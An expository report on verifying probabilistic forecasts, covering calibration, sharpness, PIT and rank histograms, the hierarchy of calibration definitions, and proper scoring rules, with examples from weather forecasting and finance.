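# Verification of probabilistic forecasts: calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules

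## What does it mean to verify a probability forecast?

Forecast verification means judging how good forecasts were by comparing them with what later happened. The name and much of the method come from meteorology, and economists, epidemiologists and financial risk managers now check their forecasts in the same way. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization panel that runs an online guide to the subject, gives three reasons to verify forecasts: to see whether they are improving, to find out what is going wrong with them, and to compare forecasting systems.

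If the forecast was 20 °C and the temperature reached 23 °C, the error was three degrees. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain can't be compared with the outcome so directly. Rain would not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten. Only a probability of exactly 0 or 1 can be proved wrong by a single day's outcome, so verifying any other probability requires a series of forecasts and outcomes.

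In an early example, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts into five groups by stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). Rain fell in 7 percent of cases when the forecaster had put the chance below 20 percent, but in only half when the forecaster had put it at 80 percent or more. A dry day did not refute any single forecast in that top group, unless the forecast was of certain rain, but the group as a whole suggests overconfidence. The finding is rough because each group had only about 17 forecasts on average. Verification evaluates a forecaster or a forecasting system over many occasions.

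### The forecast as a distribution

A single probability is enough to forecast whether it will rain, but a forecast of tomorrow's temperature needs a whole probability distribution, because a best guess of 20 °C leaves open whether 26 °C is nearly impossible or quite likely. The distribution that a forecaster issues for a quantity not yet observed is the *predictive distribution*. Each forecast has only one *outcome*, the value that then occurs.

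A predictive distribution is usually written as a *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) or a *density*. The CDF, F(x), is the probability that the outcome will be x or lower. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's high is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Then F(18) is 0.16, F(20) is 0.50 and F(22) is 0.84, so the chance of a high between 18 and 22 °C is 0.84 − 0.16, or 68 percent. The density, f(x), is the slope of the CDF, which is the height of the bell curve at x. At 20 °C it is about 0.2 per degree, so a half-degree interval around 20 °C has a probability of about 0.1. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the curve would peak at about 2 per degree.

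Weather centres often represent the predictive distribution with a sample instead of a formula. They run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the results, called an *ensemble*, as the sample. If 8 of 50 runs end with a high above 22 °C, the forecast chance of that is 16 percent.

The distribution a forecaster ought to issue depends on their *information set*, meaning what they know at the time. Someone who has seen this evening's pressure chart can reasonably put the chance of rain at 80 percent while someone with only a calendar puts it at 30 percent, and neither has made an error. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) make this precise with a simple model in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Each day, nature draws a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance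 1. It then draws the day's outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The *ideal forecaster* knows μ and issues this second distribution. The *climatological forecaster* ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Variation in μ accounts for half of this variance, and the other half remains once μ is known.

The true distribution is known only in toy examples, so the ideal forecaster is a theoretical benchmark. In practice, forecasters use the climatological forecast as the standard reference, because anyone with an archive of past observations can issue it. For the high temperature on a July day in a given town, this forecast is the distribution of past July highs there. For rain in a place where three days in ten are wet, it is a 30 percent chance every day.

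Brier made this comparison with ten actual rain forecasts, three of which rain followed. His score is a penalty that adds up squared differences between the probabilities and what occurred. The ten forecasts earned 0.19. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have earned 0.42, although that constant borrows from hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that three of the ten days would be wet. A constant 20 percent, standing in for a figure from older records, would have earned 0.44. (Brier counted the rain and the no-rain column separately, so his numbers are twice those of the version in use today.)

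### Judging only the forecasts and the outcomes

A forecast may come from a physical simulation, a regression or a hunch, and the statistician Philip Dawid thought that its origin should not matter when it is judged. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out what he called the prequential approach, combining the words "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state the principle exactly, saying that a measure of agreement between forecaster and nature should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, and not on anything else about the strategy behind the forecasts.

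The principle is easier to break than it looks. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50 percent chance of rain on Monday, and both would give 80 percent for Tuesday after a wet Monday. After a dry Monday, the first would give 20 percent for Tuesday and the second 60 percent. Monday turns out wet, so both have issued the same forecasts, 50 and then 80 percent. But if asked on Sunday for the chance of rain on Tuesday, the first would have had to say 50 percent and the second 70 percent, the averages of their two possible Tuesday forecasts. A test that used those Sunday numbers would distinguish between forecasters with identical records because of what each would have forecast after a dry Monday. Dawid and Vovk's first example of a violation is a general form of this test.

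A test that respects the principle can be quite demanding. One of their tests is a betting game. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at odds that the forecaster's probabilities make fair, without ever going into debt. If the gambler's capital grows without limit, the forecasts are discredited. Suppose a forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain every day and it rains on half the days. A gambler who believes the chance is 50 percent can place bets that multiply the capital by 0.5/0.8 on each wet day and by 0.5/0.2 on each dry one. After five wet and five dry days, the £1 has become about £9.30. The calculation uses only the announced probabilities and the weather.

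Dawid considered forecasts made one after another in time. Gneiting and colleagues extended this setting to series that can run over places or patients as well as days, and they took the standpoint of a user choosing between competing forecasters. Such a user cares how well each one performs and makes no allowance for a forecaster who had less information. The drawback of judging forecasters by their record alone is that one who reasons badly but has a good short record gets full credit, and the only protection against this is a longer record.

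### Everything in one table

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed starting from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which is how often each possible forecast occurred together with each possible outcome.

For plain yes-or-no forecasts this is a table with four cells. The working group's guide has an invented year of daily rain forecasts: on 82 days rain was forecast and fell, on 38 it was forecast and did not fall, on 23 it fell without a forecast, and 222 days were dry as forecast. One can read the table in two directions. Starting from the forecasts, rain followed on 82 of the 120 days with a rain forecast (68 percent) and on 23 of the other 245 (9 percent). Starting from the outcomes, 82 of the 105 wet days had a rain forecast (78 percent). In symbols, with f for the forecast and x for the outcome,

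p(f, x) = p(x | f) p(f) = p(f | x) p(x).

Murphy and Winkler called the first product the calibration–refinement factorization and the second the likelihood–base-rate factorization. The first is useful to someone who has a forecast and wants to know what to expect, and the second to someone who wants to know how well the forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones.

The table of the joint distribution can show differences between forecasting systems that an average error misses. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) studied 590 forecasts of the daily high in Oklahoma City. These were single-number forecasts, but the same point applies to probability forecasts. Two automated systems had almost the same mean absolute error, 3.35 °F and 3.38 °F, but the joint distribution of forecast and observed day-to-day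 changes showed that they erred in different ways. The first system forecast large changes too rarely. It predicted a change of roughly 20 °F or more on 21 days, while such changes occurred on 42. The second predicted them on 34 days, but the temperature barely moved on more than half of the days for which it forecast a 5 °F cooling. A forecaster who works from either system's output can use this information.

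The joint distribution of forecasts and observations often has too many values to estimate. Brooks and Doswell grouped the temperature changes into 11 classes, which gives an 11-by-11 table with 120 independent probabilities, and their 590 forecasts provide fewer than five for each. Comparing two systems jointly would take 1,330 probabilities. When each forecast is a whole distribution, no two forecasts may ever be the same, so a full table is not feasible. People therefore work with summaries of the joint distribution, though Brier warned in 1948 against insisting on a single index. The joint distribution also leaves out the order of the forecasts, so it would be the same whether the bad forecasts all came in one week or were spread out.

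### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three things that people mean by a good forecast. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between the forecasts and the outcomes. *Value* is the benefit of using the forecasts to make decisions.

A forecast can have high quality but little value, or the reverse. The working group's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Its example of the reverse is a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region where storms do form, but not at the spots the model marked. That forecast scores poorly on most standard measures but would still help a human forecaster write a public warning. Murphy adds that the relationship between quality and value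 is nonlinear, and that someone who measures only one aspect of quality may even find value falling as measured quality rises.

Consistency is the only kind of goodness fully in the forecaster's control. Brooks and Doswell point out that outsiders can seldom check it, because they have no access to the forecaster's judgement. A badly chosen verification scheme can also destroy it. Brier complained that forecasters found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, and he called this "hedging". The remedy is a scoring rule under which the honest forecast has the best expected score, later called a *proper* rule.

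Probability forecasts also remove a reason to exaggerate. The working group accepts that deliberately overforecasting fog at an airport may be justified, because missing a fog is so much worse than a false alarm. That is a fair defence when the forecaster must answer yes or no, but a forecaster who can state a 15 percent chance can leave the airport to decide whether that is enough to act on.

### From Brier to the two papers of 2007

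In a historical article, Murphy found that forecast verification methods received little attention before 1880. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. The theory of verifying probability forecasts begins with Brier's 1950 paper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. The statistician I. J. Good followed in 1952 with the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

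In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general condition that a payment rule must meet to motivate a forecaster to reveal his actual probabilities. He imagined a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities the weatherman quotes and the weather that follows. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that motivating the weatherman to reveal his actual probabilities was the first problem. In 1971 Leonard Savage made the same idea a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In 1973 Murphy split Brier's score into three parts, which measure how far the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies, how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is more likely from those when it is less likely, and how uncertain the weather was to begin with. In his 1984 prequential paper, Dawid proposed a check on whole predictive distributions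 that became central to forecast evaluation.

By 2007 there were scores and checks of calibration, the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. But Gneiting and colleagues showed that the most popular check could not distinguish the ideal forecaster in their toy example from the climatological one. They proposed that forecasters should aim to maximize the sharpness of the predictive distributions, meaning how concentrated they are, subject to calibration. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018), in *Verification*, equate this goal with Murphy's second and third kinds of goodness, quality and value. The match with value is loose, since sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone and value depends on who is using them.

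*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the other 2007 paper, supplied the general theory of the scores. It first appeared as a technical report (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) and treats a score as a reward, which the forecaster tries to maximize. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most later work treats a score as a penalty. This report does the same, so lower scores are better. Changing the sign converts one convention to the other. If a forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.8 and it rained, the logarithmic score is a penalty of 0.22, or a reward of −0.22 in Gneiting and Raftery's convention.

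## When is a forecast calibrated, and how is that checked?

Take all the days on which a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 80 percent of those days were wet, and the same goes for the days with a 30 percent forecast and for every other probability the forecaster used. With p for the stated probability and Y = 1 for a wet day, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | p) = p.

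Even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities will rarely match the observed frequencies exactly. If 100 independent days each have an 80 percent chance of rain, the number of wet days has a standard deviation of 4, so 74 wet days would be little evidence against the forecaster. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who gives the climatological probability of rain every day is exactly calibrated.

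Sorting forecasts into groups works for rain because the same probabilities recur, but it fails for temperature because the same distribution is seldom forecast twice. The usual solution is to convert every outcome to a common scale.

### The probability integral transform

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) is the value of the predictive CDF F at the outcome. For the earlier forecast, centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a high of 23 °C has a PIT of F(23) = 0.93, because the forecaster gave a 93 percent chance to a high of 23 °C or less. A value near 0 means the outcome was surprisingly low, and a value near 1 means it was surprisingly high.

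If the outcome Y really is a draw from a continuous, strictly increasing F, its PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any p in that range, F(Y) is at most p exactly when Y is at most F⁻¹(p), the value below which the forecast puts probability p. Therefore

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

The result is the same for every F, so one can pool the PIT of a January forecast centred on −2 °C with that of a July forecast centred on 25 °C. If the forecaster always states the right distribution, the pooled values are uniform and their histogram is flat, apart from chance variation. Dawid proposed this check in 1984, and *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) popularized the histogram.

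A forecaster's central 50 percent interval contains the outcome when the PIT lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the PIT values are uniform, these intervals therefore contain half of the outcomes, and central 90 percent intervals contain 90 percent of them.

The derivation fails when the forecast gives a single value positive probability. If a rainfall forecast gives a 60 percent chance of no rain, for example, every dry day with that forecast has a PIT of 0.6. The standard fix is to replace the PIT on each of those days with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.6, the range over which the cumulative distribution jumps. The PIT of a correct forecast is then uniform again.

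### Reading the histogram

In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) simulated 10,000 outcomes whose true standard deviation, given what the forecaster knew, was 1. Forecasts with the right centre gave a U-shaped PIT histogram when their standard deviation was 3/4, a flat one when it was 1, and a hump-shaped one when it was 5/4. If a forecast is calibrated, 5 percent of outcomes should have PIT values below 0.05. Calculating from the normal distribution, the share is about 11 percent for the narrow forecasts and 2 percent for the wide ones.

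A sloped histogram suggests bias. If forecasts are half a standard deviation too cold, about 22 percent of outcomes land in the top tenth of the forecast distribution and only 4 percent in the bottom tenth, so the histogram rises to the right. Real histograms can combine these shapes. Diebold and colleagues applied a standard normal forecast to daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index from 1979 to 1995 and got a histogram they called a butterfly, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. Too many days had very small or very large moves for a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

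Weather centres use a related diagram, the *rank histogram*, for ensembles. For each forecast, they rank the outcome among the ensemble members. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, each with probability 1/51 if the outcome is statistically indistinguishable from the members. The histogram counts how often each rank occurred over many forecasts, and its shape is interpreted in the same way as that of a PIT histogram.

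Ranks also avoid the problem of treating a small sample as the whole forecast. If ten members are drawn from exactly the right distribution, the outcome will be lower than all ten with probability 1/11, about 9 percent, but the sample's stepped CDF gives this event zero probability. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that such a sample fails the stricter definitions of calibration if its stepped CDF is treated as the forecast, even though its ranks are uniform.

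A year of daily forecasts from a 50-member ensemble gives only about seven cases per rank, so even a perfect ensemble will produce a jagged rank histogram. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) recommends merging ranks when data are scarce. Using fewer bins substantially lowers the risk of finding a fault that isn't there, and three bins are enough to show a slope, a U or a hump.

### Shapes that mislead

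Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that a U-shaped histogram can come from conditional bias as well as from a lack of spread. Suppose a forecaster states the correct spread but is one standard deviation too warm on half of the days and one too cold on the other half. Outcomes pile up at both ends, with about 13 percent in the lowest twentieth of the PIT scale. Someone who looked only at the histogram would widen the forecasts, even though the error is in their centres. Observation errors can have a similar effect, because a noisy thermometer scatters the recorded temperatures beyond the range of the ensemble even if the ensemble describes the true temperature perfectly.

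A forecast can also be faulty when its PIT histogram is flat. In the earlier toy model, the state of the atmosphere μ follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome follows N(μ, 1). A forecaster might exaggerate every departure from average by half and issue N(1.5μ, 1.25). The variance of the forecast centre's error is 1 from the day's unpredictable part plus 0.25 from the exaggeration 0.5μ. This equals the 1.25 that the forecaster states, so the PIT histogram is flat. But on a day with μ = 2, the forecast is centred on 3, and the outcome falls below that centre 84 percent of the time.

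Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, found that this kind of cancellation is plausible in operational weather ensembles. Forecasting centres often tune their ensembles by comparing the average ensemble variance with the squared error of the ensemble mean, and an ensemble with an exaggerated climate can pass that check. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning the spread to satisfy such diagnostics can make the forecasts worse. They propose checking, at each location and lead time, whether the members and the truth have the same long-run mean and variance, and whether two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member does with the truth. The exaggerating forecaster matches the truth's mean but fails the other two checks. Draws from its forecasts have a long-run variance of 3.5, compared with 2 for the truth, and they correlate at 0.64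 with each other but only at 0.57 with the outcome.

### When the cases depend on one another

A histogram doesn't show the order of the forecasts, but that order can reveal an error. Diebold and colleagues proved that correct one-step-ahead forecasts that use the whole history of a series have PIT values that are independent as well as uniform. Today's PIT value is uniform whatever happened before, so earlier values don't help predict it.

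Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) simulated 8,000 financial returns whose volatility rose and fell over time. They estimated the long-run distribution from the first half and used it as the forecast for every day in the second half. The histogram of PIT values was almost flat. But the squared distances of the PIT values from their mean were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because outcomes clustered at the extremes of the forecast distribution in turbulent periods and in the middle in calm ones. They recommend plotting such correlations for the first four powers of the distance from the mean. Correlation in the first power suggests that the forecasts miss changes in the average, and correlation in the squares suggests that they miss changes in the spread.

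*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses the economists Mitchell and Wallis's term *complete calibration* for PIT values that are both uniform and independent, and applies a typical set of tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the CDF of the PIT values and the uniform CDF. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the counts in the histogram bins with equal counts, and the Ljung–Box test checks for correlation between values one to four steps apart. Berkowitz's test converts the PIT values to a normal scale, then tests jointly for mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between neighbouring values. Diebold and colleagues preferred to start with graphs, since a rejection by a general-purpose test gives little guidance about what is wrong.

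Forecasts for more than one step ahead have dependent PIT values even when they are ideal. Suppose a forecaster issues a two-day-ahead forecast every evening. The forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday both go out before Wednesday's weather is known, so an unexpected front on Wednesday can cause errors in both. The forecast for Friday goes out on Wednesday evening and can take the front into account. Ideal k-step-ahead forecasts have PIT values that are at most *(k − 1)-dependent*, meaning that values k or more steps apart are independent. Standard tests assume that all PIT values are independent, including those fewer than k steps apart.

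For two-day-ahead forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the series into odd and even days and testing each half at half the usual significance level. With forecasts k days ahead, there are k sub-series, each tested at 1/k of the usual level. This limits the overall risk of a false alarm but leaves less data for each test. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) splits 366 days of forecasts this way, giving 183 values in each series for two-day-ahead forecasts and 122 for three-day-ahead ones.

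Dependence in space is harder to remove. A hundred weather stations under the same storm are not a hundred independent trials of the forecast, and Hamill advises using only cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) describes another source of dependence, which affects the many risk managers who use recent returns as the predictive distribution. If the window is the last 250 days, consecutive forecasts share 249 of their 250 values, so their PIT values are correlated. If all the forecasts share one fixed sample, its sampling error affects every PIT value in the same way, and adding outcomes does not average it out. In both cases the standard uniformity tests are invalid.

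### Nature and the forecaster

The histogram is only one check of calibration, and seeing what it misses requires a definition that doesn't depend on a particular diagram. Gneiting and colleagues provided a framework for this in 2007. On each occasion t = 1, 2, …, the outcome is drawn at random from a true distribution G_t, and the forecaster issues a distribution F_t. G_t reflects all the information the forecaster has, and the forecaster is ideal if F_t = G_t every time. They defined three kinds of calibration as averages over a long series of T occasions.

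*Probabilistic calibration* requires that

(1/T) Σ G_t(F_t⁻¹(p)) → p for every p between 0 and 1.

The forecaster gives the outcome a 90 percent probability of falling below F_t⁻¹(0.9), and G_t gives the true probability that it does. For the forecasts to be calibrated, these true probabilities must average 90 percent, and the same must hold at every other probability level.

*Exceedance calibration* works in the opposite direction, from thresholds:

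(1/T) Σ G_t⁻¹(F_t(x)) → x for every x.

Each forecast gives a probability that the temperature will stay below a threshold of 25 °C. For each forecast, we find the temperature that has the same probability of not being exceeded under the true distribution. These temperatures must average 25 °C across forecasts.

*Marginal calibration* requires that the average forecast distribution and the average true distribution settle down to the same limit:

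lim (1/T) Σ F_t(x) = lim (1/T) Σ G_t(x) for every x.

In weather terms, the climate of the forecasts must match the actual climate.

No one observes G_t, so a usable check has to replace it with a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed outcome. For probabilistic calibration, this gives the usual uniformity check, based on the share of PIT values that are at most p. For marginal calibration, it gives a comparison between the average forecast CDF and the share of outcomes at or below each threshold. Gneiting and colleagues plot the difference against the threshold and look for large departures from zero. The replacement fails for exceedance calibration because every quantile of a distribution concentrated on one value is that value, so the formula would return the average outcome whatever the forecasts were. Gneiting and colleagues found no obvious sample version and left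 open whether one exists.

They also showed that the three properties are logically independent by giving an example of each of the eight possible combinations. The table below uses their examples, except in the fourth row, which uses the exaggerating forecaster described above. Nature's distribution is N(μ, 1), with μ drawn from N(0, 1), unless the table states otherwise.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probabilistic | Exceedance | Marginal |
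|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Ideal, in a climate that warms forever (nature uses N(t, 1)) | N(t, 1) | yes | yes | no |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | yes | no | yes |
| Exaggerating | N(1.5μ, 1.25) | yes | no | no |
| Mean-biased | N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1), at random | no | yes | no |
| Sign-biased | N(−μ, 1) | no | yes | yes |
| Mixed | climatological or sign-biased, at random | no | no | yes |
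| Constant bias (nature uses N(0, 1)) | N(1, 1) | no | no | no |

The sign-biased forecaster has perfect information about the atmosphere but gets the sign wrong, predicting a cold day whenever a warm one is coming. The forecasts are still marginally calibrated because μ and −μ have the same distribution, so the forecasts and nature's distributions both average to N(0, 2) over many days.

The forecaster's probability of an outcome below x is Φ(x + μ), where Φ is the CDF of N(0, 1). Under nature's distribution, an outcome below x + 2μ has the same probability. Over many days 2μ averages to zero, so x + 2μ averages to x, as exceedance calibration requires.

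The fault shows up in the PIT histogram. The outcome is μ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1), so it differs from the forecast centre −μ by 2μ + ε. This difference has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, but the forecaster claims a variance of 1. About 23 percent of the PIT values fall in the lowest twentieth of the range and another 23 percent in the highest, which gives the histogram a steep U shape. The forecaster's 50 percent intervals contain the outcome only 24 percent of the time.

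### Auto-calibration

The two checks that can be carried out on data are both averages over all occasions, so errors on different occasions can cancel. A stricter definition carries over the rule for rain forecasts directly. Collect the occasions on which the forecaster issued one particular distribution F, and require the outcomes on those occasions to have distribution F:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

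A forecast is *auto-calibrated* if, across all the occasions when it states a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Gneiting and Resin (2022) take the term from Alexander Tsyplakov in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. An auto-calibrated forecast can be taken at face value, but it need not use all the available information. The climatological forecast, for example, is auto-calibrated because it states the same distribution every time and the outcomes as a whole follow that distribution.

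Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Within each group of cases with the same forecast F, the outcomes are distributed according to F. The PIT is therefore uniform within each group, as derived earlier, and so uniform across all groups, which is probabilistic calibration. The average forecast distribution also matches the overall distribution of outcomes, because the two match within each group, and this is marginal calibration.

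A forecast can be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated without being auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured this, and Gneiting and Resin proved it with an example that has only three possible outcomes, such as a season that is colder than normal, near normal or warmer than normal. In the example, the forecaster issues each of three forecasts equally often.

| Forecast: cold, near normal, warm | Actual frequencies after that forecast |
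|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each kind of season occurs a third of the time and has an average forecast probability of one third, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. The PIT check compares the share of PIT values up to 0.25 with 25 percent. After the first forecast the share is 25 percent, made up of half the cold seasons, whose PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. After the second and third forecasts it is 10 and 40 percent. The average is 25 percent, as it should be, and the same calculation gives 50 percent at 0.5 and 75 percent at 0.75. The forecasts therefore pass both checks exactly, yet when they give a near-normal season a 50 percent chance, one occurs 80 percent of the time.

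### A hierarchy of definitions

Some definitions of calibration fall between auto-calibration and the overall averages. They group the occasions by one feature of the forecast instead of the whole distribution, and Gneiting and Resin arranged them by strength. In the table, Z stands for the PIT, and the α-quantile is the value that, according to the forecast, the outcome has probability α of not exceeding.

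| Definition | What it requires | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | P(Y ≤ y given F) = F(y) | all the others |
| Conditional exceedance probability (CEP) calibration | P(Z ≤ α given the forecast α-quantile) = α | probabilistic calibration |
| Quantile calibration | whenever the forecast α-quantile is q, the outcomes also have α-quantile q | correct overall frequencies below each quantile |
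| Threshold calibration | P(Y ≤ t given F(t)) = F(t) | marginal calibration |
| Probabilistic calibration | Z is uniform | correct overall coverage of prediction intervals |
| Marginal calibration | the average of F(y) equals P(Y ≤ y) | match between forecast and actual climate |

Threshold calibration, one of the intermediate definitions, requires that on the days when the forecast chance of 0 °C or below was 30 percent, the temperature reached that level 30 percent of the time. The same must hold for all other probabilities and thresholds. CEP calibration is a different property from the exceedance calibration of 2007, despite the similar name. The hierarchy leaves out exceedance calibration, whose definition refers to nature's unobservable distribution G_t.

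When all the predictive CDFs are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range, and the forecaster chooses from a countable set of distributions, CEP, quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent. Each then implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Otherwise, these relationships can fail. Gneiting and Resin give a forecast for three outcomes that is quantile and threshold calibrated but does not have a uniform PIT.

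A forecast can satisfy all the intermediate definitions and still not be auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin show this with two equally frequent forecasts that are identical up to some value and differ above it. Below that value, outcomes can run too low after one forecast and too high after the other. Any check made at one threshold or one quantile at a time groups the two forecasts together there, so the errors cancel.

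The stronger a definition is, the harder it is to check. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for numerical quantities, because the same distribution hardly ever recurs. The intermediate definitions require many separate diagrams, and the weakest need only one. Their advice is to combine checks based on different definitions, so that a forecast has to get past several kinds of blind spot. (*Isotonic calibration*, which Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) use in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, is a slightly weaker and more workable substitute for auto-calibration.)

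Another partial remedy is to draw separate PIT histograms for different kinds of occasion. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) groups one forecaster's PIT values by whether a rival's forecast had a small, medium or large standard deviation. The exaggerating forecaster would fail a simple version of this test, because the histogram would slope one way on days with a warm forecast and the other way on days with a cold forecast.

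In a time series, PIT values can be dependent even when every forecast is auto-calibrated. The climatological forecaster is again an example, since a warm spell produces a run of high PIT values. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) therefore defines auto-calibration more strictly for a sequence. Each forecast must equal the conditional distribution of its outcome given that forecast and all earlier forecasts and outcomes, which makes the PIT values independent and uniform.

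### Why yes-or-no events are simpler

For a yes-or-no event, probabilistic calibration, threshold calibration, CEP calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent. This is easiest to see for threshold calibration and auto-calibration. The forecast is a single number p, so grouping days by the forecast chance of a dry day is the same as grouping them by the whole forecast.

It is more surprising that a uniform PIT is also enough, and Gneiting and Ranjan's proof shows why. With dry days coded as 0 and wet days as 1, the randomization described earlier gives a dry day a PIT between 0 and 1 − p and a wet day a PIT between 1 − p and 1. If it rains on a fraction q of the days with forecast p, the histogram for those days has height (1 − q)/(1 − p) to the left of 1 − p and q/p to the right. These heights are equal only if q = p. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, for example, the histogram drops from 2 to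 0.75 at 0.2.

With two categories, a forecast probability p puts a single step in the histogram at 1 − p. Forecasts with other probabilities have their steps elsewhere and can't cancel it, so the pooled histogram can be flat only if every forecast is right. A forecast for three categories has two steps, and different forecasts can have a step at the same position. In the seasonal example, the histograms for the first and third forecasts both have a step at 0.5, one down and one up by the same amount, so these steps cancel when the histograms are pooled.

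Marginal calibration remains weaker even for yes-or-no events, because a forecaster can have the right average and still be wrong every day. This happens if the forecaster says 20 percent on days when the chance of rain is 40 percent, and equally often says 40 percent when it is 20 percent.

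## Why is calibration not enough, and what does sharpness add?

A forecaster who always gives the long-run chance of rain is calibrated, but gives the same forecast on wet days and dry ones. Gneiting and colleagues (2007) used a simulation to test whether the usual checks could distinguish such a forecaster from a better-informed one.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

The simulation generates 10,000 occasions from the earlier toy model, in which μ is the state of the atmosphere and the outcome follows N(μ, 1). As before, the ideal forecaster issues N(μ, 1) and the climatological forecaster issues N(0, 2).

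The other two forecasters know μ but use it badly. The unfocused forecaster tosses a coin to set τ to 1 or −1 and issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), so half of the mixture is centred one unit too high or too low. Hamill's forecaster, adapted from an example in his 2001 paper, assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student's forecast is always centred half a unit too high and another's half a unit too low, while the third's has the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

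| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Mean CRPS | Marginal calibration plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | close to zero |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | close to zero |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | clear departures |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | clear departures |

All four PIT histograms were almost flat, and all four sets of 90 percent intervals contained about 90 percent of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. When τ is 1, the forecast's 95th percentile is 2.34 above μ, and the true chance of an outcome below it is 99 percent. When τ is −1, the whole forecast is one unit lower, so its 95th percentile is 1.34 above μ and the true chance is 91 percent. The two chances average 95 percent, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other level. The errors of Hamill's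 forecaster cancel only approximately. The two biased students put too many outcomes at the ends of the histogram and the third puts too many in the middle, so the cumulative distribution of the PIT values stays within 0.0032 of the uniform one.

The marginal calibration plot, which compares the average forecast with the overall distribution of outcomes, reveals the errors of the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster. Their forecasts taken together have variances of 2.5 and about 2.4, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. The climatological forecaster passes both this check and the PIT check, and differs from the ideal forecaster only in issuing intervals that are 41 percent wider. But it has the worst mean CRPS of the four (the CRPS, defined in a later section, is a penalty in the unit of the outcome). The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster score better despite their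 systematic errors because their forecasts use information about the day.

A bank's *value at risk* is a loss that it should exceed only rarely, for example on 1 percent of days. The usual calibration check is to count how often the bank's losses exceeded it. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) point out in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that a method using only the long-run distribution of returns and one that takes recent market conditions into account both pass this check, provided that each is correctly specified.

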